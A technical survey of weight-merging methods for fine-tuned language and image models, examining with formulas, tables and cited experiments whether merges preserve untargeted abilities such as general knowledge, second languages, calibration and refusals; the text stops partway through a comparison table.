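# Whether merging fine-tuned language and image models preserves or erodes capabilities the merge never optimised for

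## What weight merging is and which capabilities it leaves unchecked

Weight merging combines several neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights. A network stores what it has learned in these weights, and a current language model has billions of them. When two networks have the same architecture, each weight in one has a counterpart in the other, and a merge computes a single new value from each pair, in the simplest case their average. The merged network is the same size as one of the originals and takes the same amount of computation to run. Usually nobody trains it further.

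People usually merge models to combine their skills, for instance one model's mathematics with another's coding. They choose settings that make the merged model do well on those skills, but rarely test whether it keeps the parent models' other abilities, such as general knowledge, second languages, calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and refusal of harmful requests. Those abilities may survive, fade or improve without anyone noticing.

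### Fine-tuning, base models and task vectors

Developers first train a large model on broad data (pretraining), then continue training its weights on a smaller set of examples with a narrower aim (fine-tuning). The base model of a merge is the model from which every parent was fine-tuned. It may be a raw pretrained network or one that has already had instruction tuning. The difference matters because a raw network has few trained refusals to lose.

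The basic unit of most merging rules is the task vector, a term from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. Write θ₀ for the weights of the base and θ₁ for those of a parent. The task vector is the difference:

τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀

Adding τ₁ to the base reproduces the parent exactly, and adding a fraction of it gives a model partway between the two. A task vector can also be subtracted. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.

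Task vectors are small. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Language Models are Super Mario* that supervised fine-tuning usually changes a weight by no more than 0.002, while continued pretraining on new data quickly produces changes of around 0.03.

### Why a shared base makes averaging possible

It is not obvious that averaging weights should work, because a network's hidden units have no fixed order. Shuffling the units of a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, count (n!)^L equivalent versions of a network with L hidden layers of n units each. Two networks trained separately from scratch will almost certainly order their units differently, so averaging them blends unrelated weights. Fine-tuning from a common base changes each weight slightly and preserves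 the ordering, so the averaged weights still correspond.

The standard experiment, in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020), measured performance at points along the straight line between the weights of two trained image models. Performance did not dip between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but it collapsed partway between models trained from random weights, even when both had started from the same random weights. A common starting point is therefore not enough to prevent this collapse. Pretraining must already have brought the network into a wide region of low error, called a basin, and fine-tuning must keep it there.

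This holds less reliably for language models. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model on language tasks can end up in a few separate basins. He, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *MergeBench*, cite earlier work in which merging CodeLlama with Llama-2-Chat caused severe degradation, although both descend from Llama 2. The absence of a dip on one test set also does not guarantee that a merge preserves abilities the test set does not measure.

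### The merging rules

**Linear averaging** gives each parent a mixing weight wᵢ, with the mixing weights summing to 1:

θₘ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

*Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) popularised the version with equal weights, which is now also called a "soup". The same formula can be rewritten as θ₀ + w₁τ₁ + … + wₙτₙ, where each τ is one parent's change from the base model θ₀ (*THaLLE-ThaiLLM*, 2026, a report on language models for finance and Thai). An equal merge of two parents therefore keeps half of each parent's change.

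**SLERP**, short for spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc instead of a straight line. With Ω as the angle between the two weight vectors and t between 0 and 1:

θₘ = [sin((1−t)Ω) / sin Ω] · θ₁ + [sin(tΩ) / sin Ω] · θ₂

SLERP is meant to avoid the loss of length that straight-line averaging causes. The straight-line average of two vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the parents are on average, and Song and Zheng argue that this shrinkage can damage a network's internal representations. Practitioners usually apply SLERP to each weight matrix separately, and they have to apply it repeatedly to merge more than two parents.

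**Task arithmetic** adds up the task vectors and scales the sum by a single number λ:

θₘ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n this is the equal average. Larger values push the merged model further from the base.

**TIES**, defined in *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023), is meant to keep the parents' changes from cancelling each other. It first keeps the largest k% of changes in each task vector by absolute size and sets the rest to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining changes and takes the sign of the total. Finally, it averages only the nonzero changes with that sign and adds λ times the result to the base.

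**DARE**, from Yu and colleagues, drops each change at random with probability p and enlarges the survivors to compensate. If m is a random mask that equals 1 where a change is dropped:

τ̂ = (1 − m) · τ / (1 − p)

Dividing by 1 − p keeps each linear layer's expected output unchanged. DARE only thins out the task vectors, so users combine it with another merging rule, often task arithmetic.

A toy network with two weights shows the differences. The base is (1.0, 1.0), parent A is (1.4, 1.1) and parent B is (0.8, 1.3). The task vectors are (+0.4, +0.1) and (−0.2, +0.3), so the first weight increased in A and decreased in B.

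| Rule | Settings | Merged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear averaging | equal mixing weights | (1.10, 1.20) |
| SLERP | t = 0.5 | (1.12, 1.22) |
| Task arithmetic | λ = 1 | (1.20, 1.40) |
| TIES | no trimming, λ = 1 | (1.40, 1.20) |
| TIES | keep the larger half, λ = 1 | (1.40, 1.30) |
| DARE with task arithmetic | p = 0.5, λ = 0.5, A's first and B's second change survive | (1.40, 1.30) |
| DARE with task arithmetic | same settings, A's second and B's first change survive | (0.80, 1.10) |

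SLERP gives a result close to the linear average because the parents' weights point in nearly the same direction. DARE's result varies widely from one random draw to the next, but its mean over all possible draws is the linear average. In a real layer, thousands of weights contribute to each output, so these variations largely cancel.

Suppose that B's lower first weight also supports its Thai, which nobody tests. TIES sets that weight to A's value, 1.40, which removes B's change. The linear average sets it to 1.10, above the base value, while B's is below it. Scores on the two skills the parents were built for might not show any resulting loss of Thai.

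### Three origins of an untargeted capability

An untargeted capability is one that neither the settings of a merge nor the score used to choose them was meant to preserve. Whether a capability is untargeted therefore depends on the merge. For example, refusing harmful requests is a target when one parent is a model specialised for safety and the developer scores refusals, but it usually isn't when a mathematics model is merged with a code model.

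Some untargeted capabilities come from the base model, most clearly general knowledge. Every parent model started with these capabilities but may have lost some of them through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on something new. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP ViT-B/32 separately on eight classification tasks. Average accuracy on those tasks rose from 48.3% to 90.2%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, fell from 63.4% to 48.2%. The larger ViT-L/14 lost much less on ImageNet, falling from 75.5% to 72.6%. Merging can restore some of what a parent has lost. Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that specialist versions of its language model had lost part of their ability to handle long texts, and that merging a specialist with its original base recovered much of it.

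Other abilities, such as a second language or a habit of refusing requests, come from only one parent's training. Merging weakens the weight changes behind such an ability, and may weaken them further if the other parents' changes point the opposite way, as with the first weight in the toy example.

Emergent capabilities are behaviours that fine-tuning produced although no one trained for them. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an office-work agent merged from two specialist models, describes a mild case. One specialist trained only on its own pool of long tasks, yet it also improved on tool-calling benchmarks that shared no tasks with that pool. Such an ability is easy to lose unnoticed, because the developers may not know it exists.

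These origins are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Yu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly unlocks what the base model could already do. They found that deleting 90% of the changes fine-tuning made to the weights had little effect, whereas deleting 10% of the complete fine-tuned weights ruined the model. This is good evidence that most of the mechanisms the fine-tuned model relies on were already in the base model, but the remaining changes could still add something new.

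### "Preserved" compared with which model

Retention is the merged model's score on an ability divided by a reference model's score, so the same result can be a loss or a gain depending on the reference. The model made by averaging Occamy's two specialists equally scored 48.28 on WildClawBench, a test of open-ended agent tasks. Its retention is 95% relative to the better specialist (50.76), 107% relative to the weaker one (45.29), and 120% relative to the released Qwen model the project started from (40.40).

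An ability inherited from the base is best measured against the base, because a comparison with the parents hides whatever they had already forgotten. An ability that only one parent has is best measured against that parent. For the more practical question of whether ordinary training would have done better, the reference is a model trained jointly on all the parents' data. He et al. found that joint training usually gave higher scores on the targeted skills, while merged models kept more of the base's general knowledge. A merge can keep more of that knowledge than joint training does and still lose some of it. If a knowledge score falls from 60 in the base to 54 in the merge and 50 in the jointly trained model, the merge has lost a tenth of the base's score but still scores higher than the jointly trained model.

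Ratios also make merges look better when the base model was already competent. On Ilharco and colleagues' eight tasks, the ViT-B/32 base model reached 54% of the specialists' accuracy before any fine-tuning. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), a study of merging in a model that makes classification decisions, avoids this problem by measuring the share of the specialists' *gain* that survives. Under a rule fixed before the results were known, a merge counts as working only if the lower bound on that share is at least 80% and the confidence interval for the change in general accuracy stays above −2 points. The study also reports calibration error and how many individual decisions flipped relative to the starting model, which an unchanged average can conceal.

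### Gradient-free, training-free and data-free

Descriptions of merging often use "training-free", "gradient-free" and "data-free" as if they meant the same thing. A merge is training-free if no one updates the merged weights by gradient descent. It is gradient-free if no step, including the choice of settings, uses backpropagation. It is data-free if it needs no examples, not even a validation set (held-out examples for comparing candidates).

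| Method | Training-free | Gradient-free | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal linear average | yes | yes | none |
| Greedy soup | yes | yes | validation set |
| SLERP, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE | yes | yes | validation set, if the user tunes the settings |
| RegMean | yes | yes | inputs to each layer |
| Fisher merging | yes | no | examples for computing gradients |
| Evolutionary search | yes | yes | examples for scoring candidates |
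| Merge++ | no | no | none beyond the parents' weights |

Wortsman and colleagues' greedy soup adds parents one at a time and keeps each only if validation accuracy does not fall. RegMean solves a least-squares problem in each layer so that the merged outputs stay close to the parents' outputs. Fisher merging uses squared gradients to estimate how much each weight matters to each parent. Evolutionary search generates many candidate merges and keeps those with the best score. More unusually, *Merge++* (Pola and Balasubramanian, 2026) reconstructs artificial images from the parents' weights and then trains the merged model to imitate the parents on them.

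Skipping validation can lower a merged model's score. Yadav and colleagues compared tuned settings with fixed defaults on ViT-B/32. With the defaults, task arithmetic fell from 70.1% to 60.4%, below the 65.8% of a plain average, while TIES fell only from 73.6% to 72.4%. On the language model T5-base, TIES fell more, from 73.9% to 69.7%, and task arithmetic stayed at 73.2%. Most users therefore have reason to tune, and the data they tune on determine which abilities the merge is optimised for. A scaling factor λ chosen on mathematics and code problems sets how far every weight moves from the base model, including the weights that matter for Thai or for refusals.

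### Who merges models

Much of the documented industrial use of merging doesn't combine specialists but averages checkpoints, which are saved states of a single training run or of near-identical runs. Meta similarly averaged Llama 3 models trained with different hyperparameters, and the Allen Institute for AI averaged three or four checkpoints for each model in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The released base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is a weighted average of the last six pretraining checkpoints, and Nvidia chose a merged model as the base for further training in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports that none of a series of checkpoint merges was uniformly better, and that the developers kept a single checkpoint. Merging models this similar puts little at risk, so its success is weak evidence about what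 happens when specialists are merged.

*Command A* is the best-documented case of specialist merging. Cohere trained experts separately and merged them in two stages, using linear averages with mixing weights searched by hand. SLERP and task vectors brought no significant improvement. Raising an expert's weight usually improved performance in its own domain, but Cohere describes the resulting losses elsewhere as "much less predictable". Cohere tracked 500 evaluation metrics and found that the bottleneck was testing the candidate merges rather than producing them. It also trained the merged model further, partly to remove artefacts of the merge.

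Newer projects check fewer things. Occamy's developers describe averaging their two specialist models as a balancing step. The merged model beat both specialists on two benchmarks, scored between them on WildClawBench and scored slightly below the stronger one on another. Their full evaluation covers office work, tool use, coding and instruction following, but not calibration, second languages or refusal. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), on a company's in-house language model, describes using SLERP to merge experts in instruction following and function calling, then merging the result with a general expert, with settings found by grid search.

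AI agents now make such choices too. In one run from *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which an agent improves another AI system, the agent merged two models with mixing weights of 0.25 and 0.75, and the merged model solved 12 of 50 validation tasks. A merge with weights of 0.30 and 0.70 solved 5. Some of that gap may be noise because there were only 50 tasks, but the agent kept the 0.25/0.75 merge based on that score alone.

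## Theory: what averaging weights can keep and what it loses

There are two theoretical reasons to expect a merge to keep abilities that nobody checked. The merged weights may stay close to the base model's, and fine-tuning on one task may barely change what a network does with other inputs. Both reasons depend on assumptions that real merges often violate.

### Linear mode connectivity

Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if error does not rise along the straight line between their weights. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained two copies of an image classifier on the same data in different random orders. They measured error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two final sets of weights. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the mean error of its two ends. They counted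 a pair as connected if the barrier was below 2%. Copies of ResNet-20 whose data orders differed from the start of training were not connected, but copies that shared the first 3% of training were. Copies of the larger ResNet-50 had to share about the first 20% of training to be connected.

This definition uses the error on a single dataset, but the parents in a merge have usually trained on different tasks. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* that such parents may not be connected, because their losses on any one task can differ widely.

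Song and Zheng give a bound that applies to any smooth loss:

loss(average) − mean loss of the two parents ≤ (L/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

Here L is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve in any direction. The bound holds for the loss on Thai as well as on mathematics, so averaging parents that are close enough together is safe for every capability. But the bound compares the merge with its parents, not with the base model. It can also be very loose, because L is set by the direction in which the loss curves most sharply.

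### The first-order picture and weight disentanglement

Write f(x; θ) for a network's output on input x. If the weights change only slightly, the output changes roughly in proportion:

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + α₁ τ₁·∇f(x; θ₀) + α₂ τ₂·∇f(x; θ₀)

The gradient ∇f lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. Each task vector changes the output, and an equal average of two vectors adds half of each change. Averaging does not protect untargeted abilities. On a Thai prompt, for example, the output still shifts by half the change from the mathematics vector plus half the change from the code vector.

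In the doctoral thesis *Model Merging*, Crisostomi (2026) interprets task vectors as approximate gradients. After one pass of gradient descent, a task vector points roughly in the direction that most quickly reduces its task's loss. Adding several task vectors therefore resembles one training step on all the tasks together, with a loss that has no term for Thai.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the first-order approximation on CLIP image models. They added the task vectors of eight classification tasks to the real network and to a linearised copy that follows the equation exactly. With ViT-B/32, the real network averaged 71.4% accuracy on the eight tasks and the linearised copy 57.1%. With the larger ViT-L/14, they averaged 85.1% and 75.2%. Real merges therefore depend partly on nonlinear effects that the equation leaves out.

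Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues proposed another condition, weight disentanglement, which does not require the network to be linear. Let Dₜ be the set of inputs that belong to task t, with no overlap between tasks. A network satisfies the condition if:

- for x in Dₜ, f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀ + αₜτₜ)
- for x outside every task, f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + … + αₙτₙ) = f(x; θ₀)

If the second line held, the merged model would keep all of the base model's untargeted abilities. A merged mathematics and code model, for example, would answer a question about Thai history exactly as the base model does.

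Most of the evidence concerns the first line. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured how often the predictions of a model with two task vectors disagreed with those of a model with only the relevant one. The disagreement was small near the base and grew once the coefficients exceeded 1. The property seems to come from pretraining. When they fine-tuned ViT-B/32 from random weights, the specialists averaged 48.5% on their own tasks, but the merged model scored only 5.5%, which is about chance. But the disagreement measure uses only inputs from the two tasks, so it does not test the second line.

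Ordinary fine-tuning already violates that second line. Each of Ilharco and colleagues' ViT-B/32 specialists is the base plus one complete task vector, and on average they did much worse than the base on ImageNet. Developers who control the fine-tuning can reduce such side effects. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a training penalty for this purpose that needs no data from other tasks, but someone who downloads finished models cannot use it.

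Weight disentanglement does not cover some untargeted abilities. Calibration has no inputs of its own, since a model's confidence in its mathematics answers concerns mathematics inputs, where the condition allows the task vector to change anything. Requests for malicious code resemble ordinary coding requests, so a code parent's training could weaken refusals without violating the condition.

Zhou and colleagues found a related pattern inside networks, which they call cross-task linearity. At each layer, an averaged model's features are close to the average of its parents' features. They observed this in image classifiers and in the text model T5, and it became stronger with longer pretraining and more similar tasks. If it also holds on Thai prompts, a feature that both parents kept from the base model survives the merge intact, while a feature that only one parent has appears at half strength,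 which may or may not be enough for the later layers to use.

Zhou and colleagues also derive a form of weight disentanglement from cross-task linearity, using an unproved conjecture. Their theorem shows that the output is approximately a sum of one term per task vector. It does not show that each term vanishes outside its own task, the property that would protect other abilities. Their main tests also used inputs from the parents' own tasks.

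### Why small drift protects the base model's abilities

Let U(θ) be the loss on an untargeted ability that the base already has, and let δ be the drift, meaning the merged weights minus the base weights. For small δ:

U(θ₀ + δ) ≈ U(θ₀) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of U at the base and H is its matrix of curvatures. If the base sits at a minimum of U, then g is zero and the increase in loss is:

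U(θ₀ + δ) − U(θ₀) ≈ ½ κ ‖δ‖²

where κ is the curvature in the direction of the drift. *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this kind of expansion for networks that learn two tasks in sequence. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied it to fine-tuned language models.

Now suppose that two task vectors each have length 1, that they are orthogonal (at right angles), and that κ is the same in every direction. The squared drifts are:

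- equal average: ‖(τ₁ + τ₂)/2‖² = ¼(1 + 1) = 0.5
- sum: ‖τ₁ + τ₂‖² = 1 + 1 = 2

Each parent has a squared drift of 1, so the average should lose half as much of the ability as a parent did, and the sum twice as much as a parent.

An ability that only one parent has calls for a different measurement, the distance from that parent. Under the same assumptions:

| Merged model | Squared distance from the base | Squared distance from each parent |
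|---|---|---|
| Average of 2 parents | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of 2 task vectors | 2 | 1 |
| Average of 8 parents | 0.125 | 0.875 |
| Sum of 8 task vectors | 8 | 7 |

An average of eight parents is very close to the base model, so it should keep most of the base's general knowledge. It is also nearly as far from each parent as the base is (0.875 against 1), so it should lose most of what any single parent learned. Averaging more parents preserves more of the abilities inherited from the base but less of what came from only one parent.

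The calculation is only as good as its assumptions. If the task vectors are not orthogonal but have cosine similarity c, the average has a squared drift of (1 + c)/2. Parents that moved in the same direction gain nothing from averaging. A weaker result needs no assumption about angles or lengths. If U curves upwards in every direction, as it does around a minimum, then:

U(average) ≈ mean of U(parents) − ⅛ (τ₁ − τ₂)ᵀH(τ₁ − τ₂)

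The subtracted term is never negative, so the average does at least as well on the ability as the parents do on average.

The base may not be at a minimum of U. Pretraining brings a model close to a minimum for predicting its whole mixture of text, but not for Thai alone, so g·δ can be positive or negative, and drift may improve the model's Thai. A base that has only been pretrained is also not near a minimum for refusing harmful requests.

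The drift must also be small enough for the quadratic formula to hold. Watts and colleagues checked this on 60-million-parameter models that they fine-tuned on code. In these models, the formula usually overestimated the damage, especially at high fine-tuning learning rates.

Equal curvature in all directions is the least realistic assumption. *PLATE* (2026), a study of adapters for continual learning, bounds the worst forgetting by the highest curvature among the directions an update can take. Curvature also differs between abilities. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) measured it after safety training and after capability training, and suggests that higher curvature could explain why models forget safety training more easily. If so, the same drift could make a merged model lose more of its refusals than of its general knowledge.

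The base model's pretraining also affects how much it forgets during fine-tuning. Watts and colleagues gave a one-billion-parameter model a late phase of pretraining designed to lower curvature. When they fine-tuned it on mathematics, it forgot 31% less than a conventionally trained model that learned the new task equally well. Merges built on such a base should also forget less, though the experiments did not include merging.

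Weight distance alone is a poor predictor of forgetting when the updates being compared come from different training runs. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the size of the weight change did not consistently track forgetting. KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities on the new task had moved from the base model's, was a better predictor. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. Other papers found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52, and *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found some negative correlations, each based on only six data points.

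The drift argument is more useful for comparing different strengths of the same merge. The direction and κ then stay fixed, so the predicted loss grows with the square of the scaling factor λ. Raising λ from 0.5 to 0.7 nearly doubles the predicted loss. DARE also adds drift that does not appear in its average output. It multiplies a task vector's expected squared length by 1/(1 − p), which is ten when the drop probability p is 0.9.

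### What a linear merge can reach

Linear averaging and task arithmetic both produce the base model plus a weighted sum of the task vectors, whatever coefficients the user chooses. With two parents, every result lies in one plane within a space of billions of dimensions. If the coefficients must add up to 1, every result lies on the line through the two parents.

Suppose both parents lost some of their ability in Thai because fine-tuning raised the same weight, by 0.3 in one and 0.5 in the other. Any average of the two with positive coefficients raises that weight by between 0.3 and 0.5. Scaling both task vectors down would bring the weight closer to its original value, but would also weaken the skills the merge is meant to combine. If restoring the Thai requires a change at right angles to both task vectors, no choice of coefficients can produce it.

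Separate coefficients for each layer allow a wider range of merges. TIES and DARE can leave the plane because they treat each weight individually, but neither changes a weight that no parent changed. The limit applies directly only to weights, and because networks are nonlinear, a combination of two parents can behave in ways that neither does. A merge can always keep an emergent capability of one parent, since the parent itself lies in the plane, but the settings that keep it may lose the other parent's skills.

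### Merging collapse

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) show in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* that averaging can ruin the skills the parent models were trained for. They call this merging collapse and measure it as the percentage by which the merged model scores below a parent on that parent's own task.

Their main experiment used eight tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned eight models, ranging from T5-Base to Qwen2.5-14B, separately on each task. They then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each model, testing linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES, DARE and SLERP separately. Under linear averaging, the mean loss across tasks ranged from 13.7% for Qwen2.5-3B to 29.0% for T5-Base. DARE usually did worse, with a mean loss of 66.1% on Llama 3.1 8B.

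A second experiment used Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of LoRA adapters, which are small updates trained on top of a model's frozen weights. Cao and colleagues randomly picked 64 adapters for Mistral-7B and formed 25 groups of eight. They merged each group with linear averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. In about two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30%. Only one group stayed within 10% of the original models.

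The mean losses hide large differences between tasks. These are accuracies in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Task | Specialist | Linear averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | DARE | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a review positive?) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 0.0 | 94.4 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 82.9 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 82.6 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
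| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 43.7 | 21.1 |

Linear averaging lost 1.6% of the specialist's score on SST-2 and 75% on WNLI. Larger models also had this problem. On WNLI, the merged Qwen2.5-14B fell from 84.5% to 12.7%.

Some of these scores seem to reflect problems other than lost skill. All four tasks have two possible answers, so a model that guessed would score about 50% on a balanced test. A score of zero suggests the model stopped giving valid answers. The identical QQP scores match what a model would get by always answering that the questions differ. WNLI's public validation set has only 71 examples, and scores far below 50% suggest systematic errors or invalid answers. The merged models may have kept more skill than their scores indicate, but they would still be unusable on these tasks.

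Cao and colleagues tested whether the losses depended more on the task or on the merging method. Task had a highly significant effect in both experiments (p = 2 × 10⁻³⁶ and 2 × 10⁻⁷), while method had no significant effect (p = 0.575 and 0.987). This supports their view that some tasks merge badly whatever the method. The choice of method may still matter, since with Qwen2.5-7B DARE lost 62.6% on average and linear averaging lost 17.4%.

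They then tried to predict collapse. They merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5-3B specialists and compared the losses with four measures of weight conflict, including how many weights the parents had moved in opposite directions and the cosine similarity of their task vectors. None correlated significantly with the losses for any method. They also gave the parents the same inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between their hidden states (internal activations) in the last layer. This distance predicted the losses for every method except DARE, with p-values of 0.006 or lower.

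The result is useful but less secure than those p-values suggest, because the 28 pairs come from only eight models and so are not independent. The WNLI specialist's hidden states were unusual compared with those of nearly all the other models, and its pairs may account for much of the correlation. The measure also misses some failures. In one Lots-of-LoRAs group, a task that lost 30.0% under linear averaging had a lower predicted difficulty than one that gained 2.5%.

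All of these losses are in skills that a parent was trained to have. An untargeted ability that came from one parent, such as Thai, is at least as vulnerable, since nobody adjusts the mixing weights to protect it. The good SST-2 scores also show that we can infer little about one skill from success on another. The evidence is much weaker for abilities inherited from the base, because Cao and colleagues compared the merged models with the specialists and not with the base.

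The hidden-state measure could still help assess abilities the merge wasn't optimised for. A developer could run the parents on Thai prompts before merging and compare their hidden states. A large distance would be a warning that merging might damage the ability to handle Thai, but a small distance would be less informative, because two parents that had forgotten Thai in the same way would also have similar hidden states.

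### What the hidden-state bound covers

Cao and colleagues support their findings with a theorem. Let Δ² be the mean squared distance between the hidden states of the two parents that differ most, and let d be the number of dimensions in a hidden state. The distortion of a merge is its mean squared distance from whichever parent it is furthest from. Their introduction states that no averaging method can achieve a distortion below:

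Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

The formula cannot be right for two parents. If their hidden states are a distance Δ apart, the midpoint is Δ/2 from each, so its distortion is Δ²/4. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the formula gives almost Δ²/2, nearly twice that.

The proof shows that the introduction has the bound the wrong way round. It uses Jung's theorem, a geometric result from 1901, by which any set of points no more than Δ apart fits inside a ball with squared radius Δ²·d/(2(d + 1)). The expression is therefore an upper limit on the distortion of the best merge. The best merge is that bad only in the worst arrangement, where d + 1 points all lie at distance Δ from one another. The proof's lower limit is Δ²/4, because no point can be closer than Δ/2 to both of two points that are Δ apart. The correct statement is:

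Δ²/4 ≤ smallest possible distortion ≤ Δ² · d / (2(d + 1))

The theorem gives Δ²/4 as the minimum attainable distortion, which is correct for two parents but not in general. For three parents at equal distances from one another, the minimum is Δ²/3. For N parents, with N no greater than d + 1, the upper limit on the minimum is Δ²(N − 1)/(2N), or about 0.44Δ² for eight parents.

The mistake matters for the practical test that Cao and colleagues derive, which treats models as mergeable only if the upper limit fits within a chosen distortion budget. That condition is sufficient but not necessary. With a budget of 0.3Δ², the test would reject two parents even though their midpoint's distortion is within the budget.

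The upper limit also needs a stronger assumption than the theorem states. The proof assumes that an averaged model's hidden states are the average of its parents' hidden states, and attributes this to linear mode connectivity, which concerns only the loss. The proof needs cross-task linearity, which Zhou and colleagues observed to hold approximately. The theorem's version of linear mode connectivity also requires every average to have a low training loss. If that were true on all eight tasks, the collapse that the theorem is meant to explain would not occur.

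The lower limit holds without these assumptions for any single network, including one trained jointly on all eight tasks. Such a network could perform every task well even if its hidden states differed from those of every specialist. A large Δ therefore does not prove that a merge must lose an ability. The support for using it as a warning sign comes from the measured correlations.

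## Search experiments: evolutionary merging without gradients

Two merges of the same parent models can keep very different abilities, depending on the merge settings. In evolutionary merging, a program chooses those settings by scoring candidate merges with a fitness function and using the best ones to produce new candidates. The fitness function usually covers one or two skills. Experiments that also measured other abilities show how the search can affect abilities it doesn't score.

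### The first evolutionary merges

Akiba, Shing and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, introduced the method in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024; journal version January 2025). They wanted a model that could solve maths problems in Japanese, so they merged three models descended from Mistral-7B: the Japanese model Shisa Gamma and two English maths models, WizardMath and Abel. They combined DARE with TIES, and the search had only six numbers to set, a mixing weight for each parent and the share of each parent's weight changes to keep.

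The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes that distribution towards the candidates that scored best. It tried 1,000 merges. Each merge's score was its accuracy on 1,069 maths problems translated into Japanese, where an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The winning merge solved 52.0% of 250 separate problems, compared with 9.6% for Shisa Gamma, 18.4% for WizardMath and 30.0% for Abel.

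Akiba and colleagues also ran a standard suite of nine Japanese tasks, on which the average rose from Shisa Gamma's 66.1 to 70.5. One of the nine is Japanese maths, the skill the search had optimised. Without it, the average rose from 70.6 to 73.1, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 4.4. The eight remaining tasks were untargeted:

| Task | Mistral-7B (base) | Shisa Gamma | Better maths parent | Merged model |
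|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 74.0 | 91.2 | 74.7 | 89.1 |
| Inference between sentences | 44.2 | 72.1 | 51.8 | 65.7 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 63.3 | 94.6 | 90.4 | 95.4 |
| Reading comprehension | 85.7 | 73.9 | 84.6 | 89.5 |
| Quiz questions | 69.8 | 68.0 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| Summarisation | 22.8 | 25.9 | 22.5 | 25.5 |
| Pronoun resolution | 69.9 | 80.5 | 69.8 | 81.2 |
| Grammatical acceptability | 51.1 | 58.7 | 52.7 | 60.5 |

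The largest loss was in sentence inference, an ability found mainly in Shisa Gamma. The merged model kept 77% of Shisa Gamma's advantage over the base on this task. The largest gains, in reading comprehension and quiz questions, look like recovered abilities that Shisa Gamma had lost. Shisa Gamma was fine-tuned from an earlier Japanese model that scored 90.6 and 89.5 on these two tasks, and the fine-tuning lowered the scores to 73.9 and 68.0. The merge recovered nearly all of the loss in reading comprehension and a little under half of the loss in quiz questions.

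A second search, with another maths model in place of WizardMath, produced much the same pattern. Sentence inference fell to 62.3 and reading comprehension rose to 90.4. The results were worse when Akiba and colleagues merged two 13-billion-parameter models based on Llama 2. The merged model scored 31.2% on Japanese maths, up from the Japanese parent's 13.2%, but the average of the eight untargeted tasks fell from 65.4 to 64.1. Pronoun resolution fell from 74.3 to 62.3, slightly below the base model's 63.4, so the merge lost everything Japanese training had added on that test.

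Akiba and colleagues did not test refusals. They warned that their study did not cover alignment and that the merged models sometimes gave incoherent answers. They also merged Shisa Gamma with the language component of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, and left the image-processing parts unchanged. On 500 Japanese questions, the merged model scored 19.7 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, compared with 14.3 for LLaVA. They tested this model only in Japanese, so the results do not show what happened to its English.

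### Merging compared with fine-tuning on the same problems

Akiba and colleagues also fine-tuned each parent on the 1,069 problems they had used to score merges, trying both LoRA and full fine-tuning with three learning rates. The comparison offers some evidence on whether merging causes less forgetting than training by gradient descent.

| Model | Japanese maths (%) | Average of nine Japanese tasks |
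|---|---|---|
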